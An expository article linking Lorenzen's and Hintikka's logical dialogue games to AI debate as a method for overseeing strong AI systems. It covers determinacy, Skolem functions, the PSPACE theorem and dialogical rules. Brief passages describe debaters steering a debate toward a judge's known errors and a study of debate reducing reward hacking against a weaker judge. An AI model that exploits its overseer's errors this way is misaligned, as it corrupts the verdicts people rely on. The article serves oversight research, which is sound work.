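# Dialogue games in logic and adversarial AI debate

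## Logical games and AI debate: the basic ideas

In a logical dialogue game, one player defends a statement and the other attacks it. The rules of attack and defence follow the logical words in the statement, such as "and", "or" and "every". The statement holds if the defender can win whatever the attacker does. Paul Lorenzen, a German mathematician and philosopher, introduced games of this kind in the late 1950s, and the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka devised a different version soon after. The link between logic and arguing is much older. Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* that Aristotle developed his theory of the syllogism in close connection with the rules of debating. Medieval writers commonly called logic "dialectics".

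AI debate is a method for training or questioning AI systems. Two systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, and only one can win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to supervise systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. They hoped that a person who could not have found the right answer might still be able to tell which system had argued better, since each has a strong incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

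In both logical games and AI debate, whether a claim stands depends on how the game would go if both sides played as well as possible. Much of the logicians' vocabulary therefore applies unchanged to AI debate, and it is worth learning through a game that involves no logic.

### Plays and strategies

Put three matches on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one match or two, and whoever takes the last match wins. Only three things can happen:

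- The first player takes one match, the second takes the other two, and the second player wins.
- The first player takes two, the second takes the one that remains, and the second player wins.
- The first player takes one, the second takes one, the first takes the last, and the first player wins.

Each of these complete runs of the game, from first move to last, is called a play. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's move in every position the player may face. The second player has only two strategies, because only one position offers any choice. With two matches left, the second player can take one of them or both. Taking both gives the second player a winning strategy, which is a strategy that wins every play, whatever the other player does. The first player has no winning strategy but still wins one of the three plays, the one in which the second player mistakenly takes only one of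 the two remaining matches. That a player can win a play without having a winning strategy causes a good deal of trouble in AI debate, where the judge sees only plays.

Hodges and Väänänen's general definition of a logical game has four parts, (Ω, τ, W∀, W∃). The set Ω contains whatever the players may choose from. The turn function τ assigns each position to the player who moves there. W∀ and W∃ are the sets of positions and plays won by the players ∀ and ∃, respectively. Logicians name the players after the symbols for "every" and "some", and often call them Abelard and Eloise. No play belongs to both sets, and normally every play belongs to one of them, so there are no draws. There are also no scores or chance moves. A strategy for ∃ is a function that takes each position where she has the move to an element of Ω.

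The two players cannot both have winning strategies, because if they used them against each other, both would have to win the same play. It is less obvious that one of them must have a winning strategy. Logicians call a game determined when one of them does.

### Why one side can always force a win

The match game is determined, and so is every game without draws that has a limit on its length and open moves, meaning that both players see everything that has happened. The argument works backwards from the end. The rules determine who has won a finished play, so we mark each final position as a win for that player. We then mark the positions one move earlier. If the player whose turn it is can move to a position marked as a win for them, we mark the earlier position as a win for them too. If every available move leads to a win for the opponent, we mark it as a win for the opponent. Repeating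 this step eventually marks the opening position, and the player marked as its winner has a winning strategy, which is to keep moving to positions with the same mark. With one or two matches on the table, the player to move wins by taking them all. With three, every move leaves the opponent with one or two, so the player who starts loses.

This result is only partly due to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although textbooks usually credit it, backward argument included, to his 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward reasoning in it. Zermelo used set theory to define what it means for White to be in a winning position, but he cared mostly about how long a forced win could take. He answered that it never needs more moves than the game has positions. The Hungarian mathematician László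 Kalmár clearly stated the modern theorem in 1928–29. The earliest proof by backward reasoning that Schwalbe and Walker could find is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory.

Chess allows draws, so its version of the theorem has three cases: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) extends this result to every two-player game with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. If such a game has no draws, only the first two cases remain, so one player can always force a win and the game is determined.

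In 1953, David Gale and Frank Stewart extended this result to games with no fixed limit on length, provided that somebody wins every play after finitely many moves. Suppose ∀ has no winning strategy at the start. Then ∃ can avoid every position from which he could force a win. When it is her turn, at least one move must keep her safe, since otherwise he could already have forced a win. When it is his turn, no move can lead to such a position, for the same reason. So ∀ never wins, and because somebody must win after finitely many moves, ∃ does. Gale and Stewart also used the axiom of choice (a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once) to show that some infinite games are not determined. Even a very short game can fail to be determined if some moves are hidden.

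None of this shows which player has the winning strategy or how to find it. Zermelo left open whether the starting position in chess is a win for either side, and remarked that chess would no longer be a game if the question were answered exactly.

### Truth in one structure and validity in all

The games of Lorenzen and Hintikka take their moves from six expressions. Classical logic, the standard kind, reads them as follows.

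| In words | In symbols | True when |
|---|---|---|
| not A | ¬A | A is false |
| A and B | A ∧ B | A and B are both true |
| A or B | A ∨ B | at least one of A and B is true |
| if A, then B | A → B | A is false or B is true |
| every x is P | ∀x P(x) | P holds of each object |
| some x is P | ∃x P(x) | P holds of at least one object |

The row for "if" surprises most people. Under it, "if A, then B" works like a promise that is broken only when A is true and B is false. Lorenzen first designed his game for intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic in which nobody may assert "A or B" without being able to prove one of the two. A statement that contains none of the six expressions, such as "3 is less than 5", is called atomic, and the game cannot break it down further.

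Whether a statement is true usually depends on which objects it is about. For example, "for every number there is a larger one", in symbols ∀x∃y (x < y), is true of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, but false if the only numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Logicians call a collection of objects, together with the facts about which basic relations hold among them, a structure, and they always define truth relative to a structure.

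Other statements are valid, meaning they are true in every structure. For example, in any building, if one key opens every door, then every door has a key that opens it. This statement is written ∃y∀x R(x, y) → ∀x∃y R(x, y), where R(x, y) means "door x opens with key y". The converse is not valid, because in many buildings every door has a key but no single key opens them all.

In Hintikka's game, the players argue about whether a sentence is true in one given structure, which determines the truth of the atomic statements. Lorenzen's game concerns the validity of a formula, which, according to *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (2020), he proposed to analyse as the existence of a winning strategy in a two-player game. AI debate is closer to Hintikka's game in this respect, since questions about which medicine works or where to spend a holiday concern one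 structure, the actual world.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei started from the different kinds of help that a person can give to a machine that is learning. For easy tasks the person can show the machine what to do. For harder ones the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where the result may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so that a second system has to point it out. But the alleged flaw may itself be bogus, and then somebody has to point that out as well. Followed to its end, this series of objections to objections is a debate. The basic version has five steps:

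1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent has won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

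The judge needs instructions, and the paper suggests something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, so the debate continues even when the judge feels sure. It ends when one agent no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows only the line of argument that the two agents consider decisive, so it does not cover everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

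The training method is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. It had recently produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. One network can argue both sides, which keeps the opponents evenly matched, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2. Irving and colleagues use Go to illustrate the idea. A novice who cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good can ask another copy of the program for its best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

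The proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth and defend it well. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment. OpenAI added in a separate announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play was not theoretically guaranteed to reach the best play, and that people might turn out to be poor judges.

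AI debate fits the logicians' definitions fairly well, except for the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. Once the answers are fixed, the rest is a zero-sum game in which all moves are visible. If the judge followed a fixed rule and always named a winner, Zermelo's theorem would apply and one of the debaters would have a winning strategy. A human judge may decide the same debate differently on different days, so theorists of debate usually work with probabilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for instance, uses a weaker requirement than a winning strategy. The debater on the correct side must have a strategy that wins with at least a certain probability, whatever strategy the other debater uses.

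A determined game gives reliable verdicts only if the winning strategy belongs to the honest debater, the one who defends the true answer. A judge who awarded every debate to the first speaker would also make the game determined, but the verdicts would be worthless. In logic, a proof links winning strategies to truth or validity. A comparable proof exists for AI debate, but only for idealised judges. If the judge is an error-free program that runs in a reasonable time, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input's size.

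By late 2026 researchers had trained capable models through debate, with encouraging but uneven results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They found that an opposing critic made the Gemini model less prone to exploit the judge's errors, as long as the critic had to keep its objections short. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

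### Did the logicians influence AI debate?

The AI debate papers show no sign that the researchers borrowed from Lorenzen or Hintikka, although Lorenzen's first dialogue games are about sixty years older than the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues cite no dialogical logicians and nothing on game semantics, the general name for theories that explain truth or validity through games. Their PSPACE result rests on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. They say they came upon the idea while trying to understand amplification, a related proposal by Christiano and others in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer.

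Later work on debate is a little closer to that of the logicians. Kovařík and Carey cite an essay on game semantics by the logician Giorgi Japaridze as an example of how to turn theorem proving into a game. They also recommend a formal language for persuasion dialogues described by the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken, but they cite neither Lorenzen nor Hintikka. Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both begin their reviews of the earlier debate literature with the 2018 paper. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) again starts from complexity classes.

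Lorenzen and Hintikka are precursors of AI debate in the sense that they worked out an earlier form of the same idea, which doesn't imply that AI debate researchers read their work. They may have had some indirect influence, perhaps through complexity theory, where a string of "some" and "every" can also be read as a series of moves by two opponents. But independent discovery is plausible, because it had happened before. In the late 1950s the logician Leon Henkin explained such strings by asking which of two players chooses each object, and Hintikka soon extended the idea to "and" and "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it emerged only later that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already explained "every" and "some" this way in an 1898 lecture.

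## Hintikka's game: truth as a winning strategy

For Peirce, anyone who says "Every man dies" leaves the listener free to pick any man and apply the statement to him. With "some", the speaker picks. Laas (2016), in *Dialogue in Peirce, Lotman, and Bakhtin*, quotes manuscripts in which Peirce calls the speaker "essentially a defender of his own proposition". The listener is relatively hostile and looks for the interpretation that is hardest to defend. Peirce also saw that the order of the choices matters, because whoever chooses second knows the first choice. According to Marion and Pietarinen (2013), in *Editors' Introduction*, the idea went unnoticed in his papers until the 1980s. *Language-Games as a Focal Notion in Language Theory* credits Risto Hilpinen with noticing it first.

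Henkin came to the same idea through a technical problem. In the early 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski had defined truth by taking sentences apart from the outside in. "For every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is true if, for every object a, "there is a y such that R(a, y)" is true. That is true if R(a, b) holds for some object b. Each step removes one quantifier ("for every" or "there is"). Henkin considered sentences that begin with infinitely many quantifiers, such as "for every x₀ there is a y₀ such that for every x₁ there is a y₁", and so on. Tarski's procedure never reaches the end of such a string. Henkin suggested treating the sentence as a game in which two players take turns choosing objects forever. The sentence is true if the player who chooses the y's has a winning strategy.

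In 1968 Hintikka turned all of ordinary logic into such a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) traces his motive to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the activities they belong to. Hintikka thought the activity for "every" and "some" was looking for things and finding them.

### The rules

Eloise starts as the verifier, who tries to show that the sentence is true in the given structure, and Abelard starts as the falsifier, who tries to show that it is false. At each point the form of the current sentence determines what happens next. Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, gives these rules:

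| Current sentence | What happens |
|---|---|
| A or B | The verifier chooses A or B, and the game continues with that sentence. |
| A and B | The falsifier chooses A or B, and the game continues with that sentence. |
| some x is P | The verifier chooses an object a, and the game continues with P(a). |
| every x is P | The falsifier chooses an object a, and the game continues with P(a). |
| not A | The players swap roles, and the game continues with A. |
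| an atomic statement | The game ends. The current verifier wins if the statement is true in the structure, and the current falsifier wins if it is false. |

The falsifier chooses at "and", as at "every", because "A and B" means that every one of the two sentences holds. "If A, then B" needs no rule of its own, because in classical logic it means the same as "not A, or B". The verifier can therefore defend B, or choose "not A", swap roles and attack A.

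Every move removes a logical word, so the game always ends. It has no draws and no hidden moves, and by Zermelo's theorem one of the players has a winning strategy. Hintikka calls the sentence true in the structure if that player is Eloise and false if it is Abelard. (If some moves are hidden, a sentence can be neither.)

### An example with three numbers

Let the structure contain only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with addition modulo 3. This means that we add as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Consider the sentence "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0", or ∀x∃y (x + y = 0). Abelard chooses x, Eloise sees his choice and chooses y, and the game ends with an atomic statement such as 1 + 2 = 0. Eloise can win by following this table:

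| Abelard's x | Eloise's y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 0 |

She has 27 strategies, since she can answer each of Abelard's three numbers in three ways. Only this one is a winning strategy, but one is enough to make the sentence true.

Reversing the quantifiers gives "there is a y such that for every x, x + y = 0", or ∃y∀x (x + y = 0). Eloise now has to choose y first, and Abelard sees her choice before he chooses x. He can always win by answering 0 with 1 and answering either 1 or 2 with 0, so the sentence is false.

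Both games can end in the same nine pairs of numbers, and Eloise wins with the same three. The sentences differ in truth value only because a different player chooses second in each game and can respond to the other's choice.

Putting "not" in front of the second sentence gives ¬∃y∀x (x + y = 0). The players now swap roles at the start of the game. Abelard becomes the verifier and has to choose y, so Eloise can win with the strategy he used before. The negated sentence is therefore true.

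Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy at Stanford built these games into *Tarski's World*, a computer program for teaching logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such programs a very effective way to teach what sentences with quantifiers mean.

### Strategies as Skolem functions

Eloise's table is a function that assigns one y to each x. Here the function has a formula, f(x) = 2x modulo 3. Logicians call such a function a Skolem function, after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, who introduced the idea in 1920. A Skolem function for ∀x∃y R(x, y) is any function f for which R(a, f(a)) holds for every object a. A winning strategy for Eloise has to provide exactly such a function.

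If "some" comes first, Eloise moves before she knows Abelard's choice, so her Skolem function has to be a constant. The sentence ∃y∀x (x + y = 0) is false because no single y works for every x, while ∃y∀x (x + y = x) is true because y = 0 always works.

Longer sentences need several functions. For ∀x∃y∀z∃w R(x, y, z, w), Eloise needs a function f to choose y and a function g to choose w. Her strategy wins if

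R(a, f(a), c, g(a, c))

holds for all objects a and c that Abelard may choose. The function g does not need y as an input, because Eloise can work out her own earlier move from a. Abelard's winning strategies have a similar form. He needs an object c for x and a function h that chooses z in response to y, such that R(c, b, h(b), d) fails for all b and d.

We can therefore say that a sentence is true when the right functions exist, without mentioning players. Henkin did this too. He used his infinite game only as a metaphor, and his condition for truth was that an infinite series of Skolem functions exists.

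### Why the game agrees with Tarski's definition

Tarski's definition has a clause for each logical word. For example, "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, and "not A" is true if A is not true. Eloise has a winning strategy exactly when a sentence is true in Tarski's sense. We prove this one logical word at a time, assuming that the result already holds for the shorter sentences inside.

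Nothing needs to be proved for atomic statements, because the game ends at once and the winner depends only on whether the statement is true in the structure. Eloise chooses at "A or B", so she can force a win if she can force one in A or in B. Abelard chooses at "A and B", so Eloise must be able to force a win in both. At "some", she needs one object that leaves her in a winning position.

Negation depends on the game being determined, meaning that exactly one player has a winning strategy. The game for "not A" is the game for A with the players' roles exchanged, so the verifier has a winning strategy for "not A" exactly when the falsifier has one for A. Because the game is determined, this happens exactly when the verifier has none for A, which means that A is not true.

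That leaves "every x is P". If P(a) is true for each object a, Eloise has a winning strategy for each game P(a). She can combine these into a single strategy by waiting until Abelard chooses an object and then playing the strategy for that object. Conversely, a winning strategy for the whole game must contain a winning strategy for each P(a), because Abelard could choose any object.

Sandu prefers the game to Tarski's definition, even though they give the same results, because the game turns logical equivalences into methods for converting one winning strategy into another. For example, "A, or both B and C" is equivalent to "A or B, and also A or C". Suppose Eloise has a winning strategy for the first sentence. If it begins by choosing A, she can win the second game by choosing A whichever half Abelard picks, and then continuing as before. If it begins by choosing "both B and C", she must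 be able to win both B and C, so she chooses B if Abelard picks "A or B", and C if he picks "A or C".

### The axiom of choice

The argument for "every" tacitly assumes that Eloise can choose one winning strategy for each object before combining these strategies. There may be infinitely many objects with several winning strategies each. She can write out a table of choices for three numbers, or follow a rule such as "take the smallest y that works" for the whole numbers. Some infinite structures may have no such rule, and then she needs the axiom of choice to guarantee that a complete set of choices exists.

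The agreement between the two definitions is equivalent to the axiom of choice, given the other usual axioms of set theory. To see why the agreement implies the axiom, take any collection of non-empty sets and the sentence "for every set in the collection there is an object that belongs to it". The sentence is true by Tarski's definition because none of the sets is empty. A winning strategy for Eloise would be a function that picks one member from each set, and the axiom of choice is the statement that such a function always exists.

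If the axiom fails and the collection has no such function, Eloise has no winning strategy. Abelard has none either, since he would need to find an empty set in the collection. A two-move game of perfect information would therefore not be determined. The usual proof of Zermelo's theorem also relies on the axiom, because a player whose strategy is to keep moving to winning positions may have to pick one of many.

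The remedy is to let a strategy allow more than one move at a turn. In *Game Quantification*, Kolaitis defines a quasistrategy, which gives the player a non-empty set of acceptable moves instead of a single move. A quasistrategy is winning if the player wins every play in which she makes only acceptable moves. In the example with sets, Eloise's quasistrategy is "choose any member of the set that Abelard picked", which requires no choices in advance. Wilfrid Hodges proved that, with quasistrategies, the game agrees with Tarski's definition even without the axiom of choice, as recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Independence Friendly Logic*.

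Forster (2006), in *Deterministic and Nondeterministic Strategies for Hintikka Games in First-Order and Branching-Quantifier Logic*, shows that this decision can affect whether a sentence is true in a particular structure, but never which sentences of ordinary logic are valid. Truth can differ in a structure where every object has an arrow to at least one object but no infinite path follows the arrows, which is possible only if a weak form of the axiom of choice fails. In such a structure, "For every x there is a y that x has an arrow to" is true if Eloise may leave her options open. If she needs a function f, the sentence is not true, because a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on would be an infinite path.

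Hintikka rejected the remedy and insisted that ordinary strategies, which fix a single move, give the correct account of truth, and that this vindicates the axiom of choice. In *A Proof of Nominalism*, he argues that a sentence is true if there are objects that bear it out. For ∀x∃y R(x, y), the right y may depend on x, so he concludes that the existence of these objects amounts to the existence of a function. On this view the axiom of choice is a truth of logic, and Zermelo, who drew up his axioms for set theory partly to defend it, did not need them for that purpose.

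This argument is unlikely to convince anyone who doubts the axiom. A doubter accepts that each x has a suitable y, but denies that there must therefore be a function assigning such a y to each x, and Hintikka assumes this disputed step. The game does not settle the matter, since it works whether or not strategies must be single-valued. Hodges and Väänänen similarly argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the axiom comes in because Hintikka requires single-valued strategies, not because he uses games.

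AI debate avoids the problem because its moves are finite strings of text, which we can order by length and then alphabetically. A debater with several good moves can always choose the first one in that order.

### Debate as Hintikka's game

Irving and colleagues arrived at the same kind of game through complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that reads the question q and the whole debate and declares a winner. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube.

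Suppose q is a yes-or-no question, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Alice makes the first statement x₀, Bob replies with x₁, and so on for n statements. H outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. With an odd number of statements, so that Alice also speaks last, she has a winning strategy exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, leading H to decide in her favour. Hintikka's rules for this sentence are the rules of the debate. Alice is the verifier and Bob the falsifier. The objects they choose are statements, and the judge's verdict is the atomic statement at the end. Alice's Skolem functions give her response to anything Bob may have said.

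The longer the debate, the harder the questions it can decide. Irving and colleagues match each length to a class of problems and to a way of training AI systems:

| Number of statements | "Yes" is correct if | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | two-round games |
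| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE | games of variable length |

Problems in P are those the judge could solve alone. For problems in NP, the judge may be unable to find a solution but can check one that somebody else supplies. With two statements, Alice offers a solution and Bob looks for a flaw in it.

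### The PSPACE theorem

The last row of the table is the main theorem of the 2018 paper: debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, given optimal play, a suitable polynomial-time judge, and polynomially many statements.

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are strings of "some" and "every" followed by a formula made with "and", "or" and "not", whose variables can only be true or false. For example, ∃x∀y ((x or y) and (x or not y)) is true, because the verifier can make x true and win whatever the falsifier chooses for y. Irving and colleagues use a theorem from Sipser's textbook that a polynomial-time program can translate any question of a PSPACE problem into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is "yes". The judge H therefore translates q into such a formula, treats the debaters' statements as choices of "true" or "false" for its variables, and works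 out the result. With optimal play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

Sipser's theorem is surprising because a program with a polynomial amount of memory may run for an exponential number of steps, far more than the judge could follow. But the judge doesn't need to follow them all. Suppose Alice claims that a program gets from state A to state B in 1,024 steps. She must name the state M that it reaches halfway. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves, A to M or M to B, must be wrong, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then names the midpoint of that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each round can be written in a formula as "there is a midpoint such that for every choice of half…", so the number of quantifiers grows only with the number of halvings.

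Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes up to a very large number. For example, the numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven.

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and that there are two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second figure.
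3. Alice says that there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15.

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step and then that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but it has to be in some part of the range, and Bob can follow it there. If she had correctly said six, she could have given correct figures at every step, and Bob would have had no way to win. Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers with 100 binary digits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to count.

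Conversely, debates of this kind cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. A program can work out who wins by trying all possible debates one after another and reusing the same memory for each. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

### What the correspondence assumes

In both games, one wrong verdict can reverse the result. If the judge in the three-number game wrongly believed that 1 + 2 is not 0, Abelard could choose 1, and Eloise would have no winning reply. The judge would then find ∀x∃y (x + y = 0) false because of a mistake about one of nine atomic statements. In the debate about primes, a judge who thought that 15 was prime would let Alice win with a false total. Optimal play makes this worse, since a debater who knows of such an error will steer the debate towards it. Hintikka's game avoids the problem by taking the truth of atomic statements as given,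 and the theorem avoids it by defining the judge as always right about who has won.

In the theorem, we can also choose a judge program H to suit each PSPACE problem, with a fixed format for the statements and a fixed way to evaluate them. A human judge, however, brings the same knowledge and blind spots to every question.

The theorem assumes that the players never miss the best move and have unlimited computing power to find it. Bob can refute Alice's total only if he knows which half contains the error. For very large numbers, finding this out may be as hard as counting the primes himself. If he picks a half whose figure is correct, Alice can defend it truthfully to the end and win with a false total. Under Hintikka's definition, a sentence is true if a winning strategy exists, even if nobody can find the winning moves. In some infinite structures, no computer program could find them.

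Hintikka (1998), in *The games of logic and the games of inquiry*, distinguished the games that define truth from games of inquiry, in which we already know what truth means and are trying to find out what is true. He warned against conflating them. AI debate follows the rules of a truth-defining game but is meant to find out what is true, so it needs players who can find good moves. Irving and colleagues accordingly call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can learn to do, and that the limits would come from the systems' own capacity and our ability to train them.

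## Lorenzen's game: validity as a winning strategy

Hintikka's game requires a structure that determines whether each atomic statement is true. The game that Lorenzen developed with his student Kuno Lorenz can be played without one, because the players argue only from what they have said to each other. A winning strategy in this game shows that the formula being debated is valid.

Lorenzen presented the idea at a philosophy congress in Venice in 1958. His talk, which appeared in Spanish as *Lógica y agón* (Lorenzen, 2024), starts from the Greek word *agon*, meaning contest. He argued that the Greeks developed logic largely to impose rules on debates with the sophists, who could make false claims look true. In his view, modern logicians had turned this contest into solitaire, in which one person starts from true statements and derives others. They also had no good explanation for the dispute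 that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer started in 1907 by denying that "A or not A" always holds. Lorenzen thought that only people who had heard Brouwer in person understood his reasons, and he wanted an explanation that anyone could follow.

According to Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, Lorenzen mainly wanted to determine which mathematical statements have a definite meaning. Requiring a method for deciding whether each statement is true would exclude too much, so he asked instead that two people be able to argue about the statement under rules that always produce a winner. Lorenz later made this the definition of a proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) quotes his definition. On this view, people understand a statement if they know how to attack and defend it.

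### The game of 1958

Lorenzen's first example uses strings of the signs + and ○. Anyone may write down +, add ○ to the end of a string already made, or put a + on both sides of it. If the proponent claims the string ++○+, the opponent may demand to see it made, and the proponent writes +, then +○, then ++○+. The proponent may also claim that nobody can make ○+. The opponent must then try to make it, and will fail because every string made under these rules begins with +.

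"If x, then ++x" is a conditional claim, so the proponent doesn't have to make anything until the opponent has made some string x. The proponent then has to make ++x. A safe way to do this is to copy the opponent's steps with ++ in front of every string. The copy begins with +++, which the proponent gets by putting a + on each side of +.

This claim is safe only because of the particular rules for making strings, but some claims are safe under any such rules. Suppose the proponent claims that if A leads to B, and B leads to C, then A leads to C. The opponent attacks by granting both conditions and making A. The proponent copies the opponent's steps for making A, which obliges the opponent to make B. The proponent then copies B, which obliges the opponent to make C, and finally copies C. Lorenzen took the logically valid statements to be those that a proponent can defend in this way without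 risk.

### Attack and defence

In 1958 only "if", "not" and "every" worked like this. Lorenzen handled "and", "or" and "some" by adding rules for making strings. Dialogical logicians now have a rule of attack and defence for each of the six expressions, which they call a particle rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives these:

| One player states | The other player attacks by | The first player defends by |
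|---|---|---|
| A and B | asking for A or asking for B | stating the one requested |
| A or B | asking which | stating A or stating B |
| if A, then B | stating A | stating B |
| not A | stating A | (no defence) |
| every x is P | choosing a name a | stating P(a) |
| some x is P | asking which | choosing a name a and stating P(a) |

The rules are the same for both players. The attacker and the defender make the same choices as Hintikka's falsifier and verifier. "If" now needs its own rule, because in intuitionistic logic "if A, then B" does not mean the same as "not A, or B". A player who has stated "not A" cannot defend it and can only attack A in return. Neither player can attack an atomic statement.

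Particle rules do not determine whose turn it is or how often a player may attack. For this the game needs structural rules, and the intuitionistic version has the following:

- The proponent begins by stating the thesis, which must contain a logical word. The players then take turns, and every move is an attack or a defence allowed by the particle rules.
- The proponent may state an atomic statement only if the opponent has already stated it. This is the formal rule.
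- A player who faces several unanswered attacks may answer only the latest.
- A player may answer each attack only once.
- The opponent may attack each of the proponent's statements only once, while the proponent may attack the opponent's statements repeatedly.
- The proponent wins if the opponent has no move left.

One example is the thesis a → (b → a), where a and b are atomic. It means that if a holds, then a still holds when b holds too.

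| Move | Player | Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proponent | a → (b → a) | states the thesis |
| 1 | opponent | a | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | proponent | b → a | answers move 1 |
| 3 | opponent | b | attacks move 2 |
| 4 | proponent | a | answers move 3 |

The proponent may state a at move 4 because the opponent stated it at move 1. The opponent cannot attack an atomic statement and has already attacked everything else, so the proponent wins. If the thesis were a → (b → c), the proponent would have to state c at move 4. The opponent would not have stated c, so the proponent would lose.

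The limits on repetition also affect which theses the proponent can defend. Suppose the thesis is "not (a and not a)". The opponent attacks by stating "a and not a". The proponent attacks this twice, asking first for a and then for "not a", and finally attacks "not a" by stating a, which the opponent has already conceded. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins. If the thesis is "a or not a", the opponent asks which, and the proponent has to say "not a" because the formal rule excludes a. The opponent attacks by stating a. The proponent could now answer the original question with a, but has already answered it and so loses. This result agrees with Brouwer's rejection of the law of excluded middle. A version of the rules that allows second answers yields classical logic.

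### The formal rule

Lorenzen's first version did not include the formal rule. In that version, a player who asserted a string could be required to produce it. *Material dialogues for first-order logic in constructive type theory* traces the rule to Lorenz's 1961 dissertation. Lorenzen and Lorenz also studied dialogues in which the players argue about atomic statements, but most later work uses the formal rule because it simplifies the game.

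Under this rule, every atomic statement in the play comes from the opponent, who makes it while attacking the thesis or answering questions about earlier attacks. A proponent who can always win therefore needs only the form of the thesis and the opponent's concessions. Nobody needs to know whether a is true, or even what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the idea in Plato's *Gorgias* that the best support for an assertion in an argument is the other side's agreement.

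Only the proponent has to obey the formal rule. Krabbe defends this inequality with an example in which Abelard believes in an omnipotent God and Eloise wants to criticise his position on its own terms. Her thesis is that if God is omnipotent, he can create a stone that he cannot lift. She need not believe this herself, only maintain that Abelard cannot reject it given his other beliefs. Abelard attacks the thesis by granting that God is omnipotent, and Eloise then has to argue from that concession to the claim that God can create such a stone.

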